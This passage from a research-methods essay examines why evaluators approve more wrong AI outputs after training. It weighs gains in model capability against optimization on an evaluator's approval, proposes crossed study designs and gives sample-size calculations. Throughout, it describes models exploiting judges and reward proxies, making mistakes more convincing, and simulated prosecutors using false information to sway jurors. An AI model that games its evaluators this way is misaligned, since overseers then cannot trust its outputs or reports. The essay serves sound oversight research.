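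In a brief test, Gao and colleagues optimized models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The larger model gained less from optimization. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. If that gap measures exploitation, the effect of optimization on exploitation barely depended on model size.

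The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from their starting points. A larger model could still exploit a reward more in practice if the same amount of training moved it farther. Gao and colleagues also tested only two sizes, both tiny by current standards. Sudden changes like those Pan and colleagues found could occur at a size they did not test. Neither study measured false positive rates. Pan and colleagues' rewards did not come from evaluators' verdicts, and Gao and colleagues compared the scores of two reward models.

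Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. In their experiments, when the model trained alone, the stronger judge delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. But they tested only one starting model, so they cannot say how much sooner a more capable model would have found the same flaws.

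## Study designs that separate the two causes

A full study would measure evaluators' errors in all four combinations of capability and training signal. None of the experiments described so far does this. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) comes closest.

Zhou had small Qwen3 models solve grade-school word problems and judge their own answers without seeing the right ones. Training then taught each model to prefer the answers it had approved. The approval rate of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the gold label. Accuracy then rose by 3 points and the approval rate by about as much, so the inflated approval rate in the first run came from training on the model's own approval.

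The study is less informative about capability. Each model's judge was an untrained copy of that model, so larger models also had larger judges. Zhou also compared models that reasoned in writing with models that did not, but the written reasoning probably changed what the judge had to read as well as how often the answers were right. A full study has to vary the model while keeping the judge the same.

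### The crossed design

Researchers would start with two models from one family that differ in one specified respect, such as a tenfold difference in pretraining compute. They would train one copy of each model on the oracle reward and another on a proxy for the evaluators' approval. All four training runs would use the same problems, algorithm, number of steps and penalty for straying from the starting model.

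Zhang ran a comparison of this kind in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), with one capability level at a time. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned reward for passing the three or so tests that come with each problem in a public set of Python exercises. The other had to pass about 100 extra tests per problem. Only the tests differed, and Zhang committed to the main analyses before collecting the data.

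The same evaluators would then judge outputs from all four trained models without knowing which model wrote each one. Each evaluator should see a question only once, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and judge equal numbers of outputs from each model. Rotating the models achieves both. One evaluator sees the first question answered by one model, the second by another, and so on, and the next evaluator starts the rotation one model later. Each model's outputs should be half correct and half wrong, so that evaluators cannot learn during the session that one style of answer is usually right.

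The gold labels must come from a source other than the evaluators or the proxy, and they need checking too. In Zhang's main experiment, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. An audit confirmed that only 48% of them were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. A researcher who trusted the extra tests would have counted about twice as many false positives as there were.

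### Matching accuracy between the arms

Measuring the optimization effect requires comparing equally accurate models, but training on different rewards tends to make accuracy diverge, as it did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. In Zhang's experiment, the two arms ended within 0.2 points of each other on new problems, so matching them on accuracy would have been easy.

When the arms differ in accuracy, researchers can save copies of each model throughout training and pair copies with the same accuracy. For example, if an oracle-trained model ends at 77%, they can use an earlier copy that scored 72%. But that copy has had less training, so it will lack any change in style that comes with long training.

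An approval-trained model can also reach the same accuracy twice, once while it is improving and again after it has started to exploit the judge. The judge will probably be less reliable the second time. Both comparisons are valid because they measure the effect of optimization under lighter and heavier pressure, but a study that reports only one should specify which.

Researchers could instead slow down the oracle arm, for example by giving it fewer problems, so that both arms reach the same accuracy after the same number of steps, but the arms would then also differ in their training problems. Adding random errors to the oracle reward may not slow learning much, because the errors average out. Zhang cites experiments in which error rates of up to 15% did little damage.

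Two models with identical test scores are only approximately matched. With 1,000 test questions, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the models' true accuracies could easily differ by 2 points. If researchers pick the best-matching pair from dozens of saved copies, some of the match will be luck, so they should confirm it on fresh questions. It is more reliable to measure the false positive rate at several points in each arm, plot it against accuracy, and compare the two curves where they overlap.

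### How many outputs the study needs

Suppose the false positive rate is 40% in one cell and 55% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs:

wrong outputs per cell = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.55, this comes to about 170. The factor of 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

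An interaction is harder to detect because the uncertainty in all four rates adds up. With the invented rates used to define the two causes (30%, 45%, 40% and 70%), detecting the 15-point interaction takes about 320 wrong outputs per cell, or nearly 1,300 in all. At ten minutes each, judging them would take more than 210 hours, and measuring false negatives with the same precision would roughly double that time. Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours for their main study. Extending one of their settings to four cells of about 100 shared failures each would have given them about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 15-point interaction. Detecting an interaction half as large would take four times as many outputs.

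A strong model also makes few mistakes to study. If it is right 80% of the time, 320 wrong outputs require 1,600 questions.

These figures hold only if the verdicts are independent, which they rarely are. Zhang's 2,821 programs included many attempts at the same tasks. If the programs were independent, the 48% figure would have a margin of about 2 points either way. Zhang's interval accounts for the repetition and runs from 36% to 61%, about as wide as 66 independent programs would give.

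Repetition does less harm if every question appears in all four cells and every evaluator judges outputs from all four, because hard questions and lenient evaluators affect each cell alike. The analysis should still allow for differences between people and between questions. Recchia and colleagues planned to do this in a study with 192 participants, but some of their statistical models did not produce stable estimates, probably because each participant answered only four questions, which gave too little information about each person.

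Results also vary between training runs, and that variation can't be estimated from a single run, even with thousands of outputs. Zhang therefore treated each pair of runs, rather than each program, as one observation. With five pairs, the smallest one-sided p-value an exact test can give is 1/32, or 0.031, and only if all five differ in the same direction. With four pairs, the smallest is 1/16, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level.

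### The trap of looking only at wrong outputs

A stronger model's false positive rate can rise merely because its remaining mistakes are on harder questions, as an earlier example showed. If its mistakes also become more convincing, the overall rate mixes the two changes. Suppose there are 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the stronger model fails only where the weaker one also fails:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
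|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered wrongly | 40 | 10 |
| Share of those wrong answers approved | 20% | 40% |
| Hard questions answered wrongly | 80 | 60 |
| Share of those wrong answers approved | 60% | 65% |
| False positive rate, all wrong answers | 47% | 61% |
| False positive rate, shared failures only | 54% | 61% |

The stronger model's mistakes are more convincing here, by 20 points on easy questions and 5 points on hard ones. The unmatched comparison shows a rise of about 15 points, but half of that arises because most of the stronger model's failures are on hard questions. Counting only shared failures removes this distortion and leaves a rise of 7 points. That figure mainly describes hard questions, which make up 60 of the 70 shared failures. If easy and hard mistakes counted equally, the rise would be 12.5 points.

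The best remedy is to report the rate separately for each level of difficulty, then average the rates using fixed weights. This requires enough wrong answers to easy questions, and a strong model gives few. Researchers can find more by drawing many answers to each question. Zhou, Xu and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from each of their models, then had the judges assess a balanced sample of right and wrong answers.

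Zhou, Xu and colleagues found no clear relationship between a problem's difficulty and how often AI judges caught wrong solutions to it, which suggests that the trap is less serious for these judges than the invented numbers imply. The judges did reject more correct solutions to harder problems, so matching may matter more for the false negative rate. The bias is reversed for that rate, because the questions that both models get right are mostly easy.

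Looking only at approved outputs is just as misleading. In one arm of Zhang's experiment, 50% of all programs passed both the original tests and the extra ones. In the other arm, 50% of all programs passed the extra tests. If we count only the programs that passed the original tests, the first arm's figure rises to 82%, which makes it look far better than the other arm.

### What cheaper designs can show

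Few groups can afford the full study. Several partial designs hold some things fixed and test a prediction on which the two causes differ:

| Design | What stays fixed | Prediction if capability is the cause | Prediction if optimization is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise N or β in steps | Starting model, tasks, evaluator | No rise in false positives at a given accuracy | False positives rise with the pressure |
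| Use evaluators unlike the training judge | Outputs | Equally skilled evaluators all make more errors | The increase is largest for evaluators that resemble the training judge |
| Compare both error rates | Tasks, evaluator | False negatives may rise too, if correct answers become hard to follow | False positives rise, while false negatives fall or stay level |
| Rewrite outputs in a neutral style | Answers and reasoning | The gap between stronger and weaker models mostly remains | The gap between the training arms shrinks |
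| Plant the same errors in each model's text | The mistakes | Evaluators miss more in the stronger model's text | Evaluators miss more in the approval-trained model's text |
| Give evaluators time, tools or expertise | Outputs | Subject knowledge helps most | Checks that the training judge lacked help most |

None of these predictions is certain, because each cause can work in more than one way. For example, a stronger model may write better, in which case a neutral style would also narrow the gap between stronger and weaker models.

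### Raising the pressure in steps

Best-of-N selection is the cleanest version of this test because the model stays the same. If people approve more of the wrong outputs as N grows from 1 to 4 to 16, greater capability cannot be the reason. Zhou found the same kind of inflation with selection alone in programming and competition mathematics.

But selection changes accuracy, and with it the set of questions that the system gets wrong. Researchers can avoid this by drawing N wrong answers to each question and showing people the one that the proxy scores highest. Accuracy is then zero at every N, and the questions never change. Kirchner and colleagues used a related control when they tested their verifiers. For each problem, they mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions before the verifier picked the one it scored highest, so a more accurate prover had no advantage.

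Raising the pressure during training is closer to what developers do, but the results are harder to interpret because the model may also get better at the task. The number of training steps is a poor measure of pressure. Wei and colleagues trained their simulated prosecutors for the same 100 steps against different jurors, and the rate of using false information reached 73% with a neutral juror and nearly 100% with a stubborn one. The KL divergence from the starting model would be a better scale for comparing such runs.

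A flat result can also mislead. In Zhang's main experiment, the share of approved programs that were wrong hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. A wrong program that passed the tests received the same reward as a correct one, so training usually didn't favor it. Training could favor wrong programs only when every approved program in a batch of attempts was wrong, which happened in 12 to 14% of the batches with any approved program. A judge that scores some wrong answers above correct ones would push models toward wrong answers much more strongly. Zhang's models were also very small, and the main runs lasted only 400 steps.

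### Other evaluators and the other error rate

To test whether a model has learned the quirks of one judge, researchers can show the same outputs to judges that played no part in training. Zhou did this with the 4-billion-parameter model's answers. The false negative rates in this table follow from the figures that Zhou reports:

| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
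| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 3% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 25% → 35% |

Approval of wrong answers rose most for the training judge and least for Llama, which fits the optimization prediction. But it rose for every judge, although the model had not become more accurate. An increase across all evaluators therefore does not prove a capability effect, since different judges can share a weakness. The test is more informative when the increase is confined to judges like the one used in training, because greater skill should not raise approval from only one family of judges. Even when three judges from different families had to agree, they approved 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

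The second column helps rule out leniency alone, which would have lowered the false negative rate. Llama rejected more correct answers while also approving more wrong ones. For the training judge, d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.5.

Comparing the two error rates does not separate training against the evaluator from deference to a trusted model, because both produce the same pattern. Hiding the model's identity does not stop evaluators from coming to trust it during the session as they notice that most of its answers are right, which is another reason to balance correct and wrong outputs.

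### Rewriting outputs in a neutral style

According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who read fluent, well-organized answers were more likely to fill in gaps themselves and explain away contradictions.

Researchers can measure how much of the optimization effect comes from wording by having another model rewrite every output in one plain format, keeping the claims and their order. Evaluators judge either the original or the rewritten version. If the approval-trained model's false positive rate exceeds the oracle-trained model's by 20 points with the original wording and by 5 points after rewriting, wording accounts for about 15 of the 20 points, and the rest comes from which mistakes the model makes.

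The rewriting model can spoil this by correcting a mistake, adding one or smoothing over a contradiction that would have alerted the reader. Researchers can compare the final answers automatically, but they have to check at least a sample of the reasoning by hand. Rewriting may also make a clumsy answer more convincing. The gap between the arms would then shrink because the oracle-trained model's mistakes are harder to spot, so researchers should report the rate for each arm as well as the difference.

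Wording probably matters little in some cases. Zhou found that the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before. They were tidy but contained wrong arithmetic, which a plain rewrite would preserve.

### Planting known errors

Researchers who insert an error into an output know what is wrong with it, even when the task has no reference answer. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method to test whether experts notice an AI judge's mistakes. The AI judge scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, and the researchers changed some of the scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience then reviewed the scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

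| Type of score | Share that experts flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| All 26 planted errors | 44% |
| Too high | 51% |
| Too low | 40% |
| Off by 2 points | 29% |
| Off by 3 points | 41% |
| Off by 4 points | 55% |
| Correct scores | 10% |

These rates imply a d′ of about 1.1, so the experts had a modest ability to tell good scores from bad ones. They missed nearly half of the errors that were off by 4 points, the most the scale allows, even though Dong and colleagues had kept only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video. But there were only 26 errors, and the reference scores came from a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments.

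Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than a model's own. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared two sets of flawed programs by ChatGPT. In one, contractors had inserted subtle bugs and tried to make sure that an AI critic would sometimes miss them. The other contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which a human rater had already noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. But the natural set left out every bug that the raters had missed, so this result doesn't show that natural bugs are generally easy to catch.

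The type of error also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a 60% detection rate for 90 errors planted in AI papers, ranging from 67% for mathematical errors to 54% for wrong cross-references. A different mix of planted errors could change any of these totals considerably.

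None of these studies compared models trained on different signals. Researchers could do so by inserting the same error into each model's solution to the same problem. If evaluators miss the error more often in the approval-trained model's solution, something about the surrounding text makes it harder to notice. This design would still not capture the full optimization effect, because training on approval also changes which mistakes a model makes, and here the researchers choose the mistakes.

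### Giving evaluators time, tools or expertise

Equipping evaluators better should reduce errors of both kinds, so a reduction alone is little evidence of the cause. Researchers can learn more by testing whether errors fall more for the approval-trained model than for an equally accurate oracle-trained one. For example, if programmers get a tool for generating difficult test inputs, their judgments should improve most on programs from a model that learned to pass only simple tests.

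Extra time does not reliably help. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, doing research made people more confident even in wrong answers. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code, yet they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than AI critics did. The researchers attribute this mainly to how few comments the contractors made, but also to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

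Zhou separated a judge's knowledge from its procedure more clearly. The judge approved 72% of the wrong answers when it had to recompute the answer with the model's answer in view, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. It could solve about 93% of these problems by itself, so it had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it when it could see the model's answer.

Other studies could borrow this idea by first recording which questions each evaluator can answer alone. If evaluators approve wrong answers because they lack knowledge, these false positives should cluster on questions they cannot answer alone. False positives on questions they can answer must have another cause, such as persuasive presentation or misplaced trust. That cause need not be training on approval, since Zhou's judge already approved 65% of wrong answers before the training began.

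A drawback of committing to an answer first is that an evaluator that gets the question wrong will reject every correct answer. On problems beyond the evaluator's ability, the procedure replaces false positives with false negatives.

### Whether the results apply where gold labels are scarce

All these designs need gold labels, which mostly exist for tasks where checking is easy. On those tasks, developers can train on the labels directly and hardly need evaluators. Tasks that depend on human judgment, such as assessing a research plan, have no gold labels, and evaluators may make different errors on them. If so, even a perfect crossed experiment on school mathematics would do little to explain the errors evaluators make on tasks where their judgment is needed.

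A task can be easy for the researcher to check and hard for the evaluator. Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to measure accuracy but withheld them from the evaluator, to imitate tasks where nobody has such answers. This makes the evaluator's position realistic, but the mistakes may still be unrepresentative of those in the tasks being imitated. Experts can dispute the weaknesses of a research plan, for example, in a way they can't dispute a wrong number in a mathematics problem.

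Another approach is to collect better labels. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides expert judgments of each step in AI solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems. It also reports that models judged their own steps correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. This only shows that the models did better than a judge that approves every step. If 80% of a model's steps are correct, such a judge is right about 80% of them.

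Expert labels can also be wrong, and AI assistance can reveal some of the errors. McAleese and colleagues had an AI critic examine ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic claimed to find a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that it deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating substantially in 6% of cases. The critic had chosen which answers to review, so the gap does not show how much the critique itself helped. Labels produced this way also depend on AI judgment, which is a problem if the evaluator under study is a similar model.

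Planted errors avoid the need for a reference answer, but they show only whether evaluators catch mistakes that someone thought to insert.

The most practical compromise may be to train on tasks that are easy to label and test on tasks that are hard to label. Researchers could train both models on mathematics and programming, then have evaluators judge their work on a few hundred harder tasks that experts have carefully labeled. A higher false positive rate for the approval-trained model would show that its convincing mistakes carry over to work that is hard to check. Equal rates would not rule out the optimization effect, because it could still appear in a model trained on approval for the harder tasks, which this design does not test.
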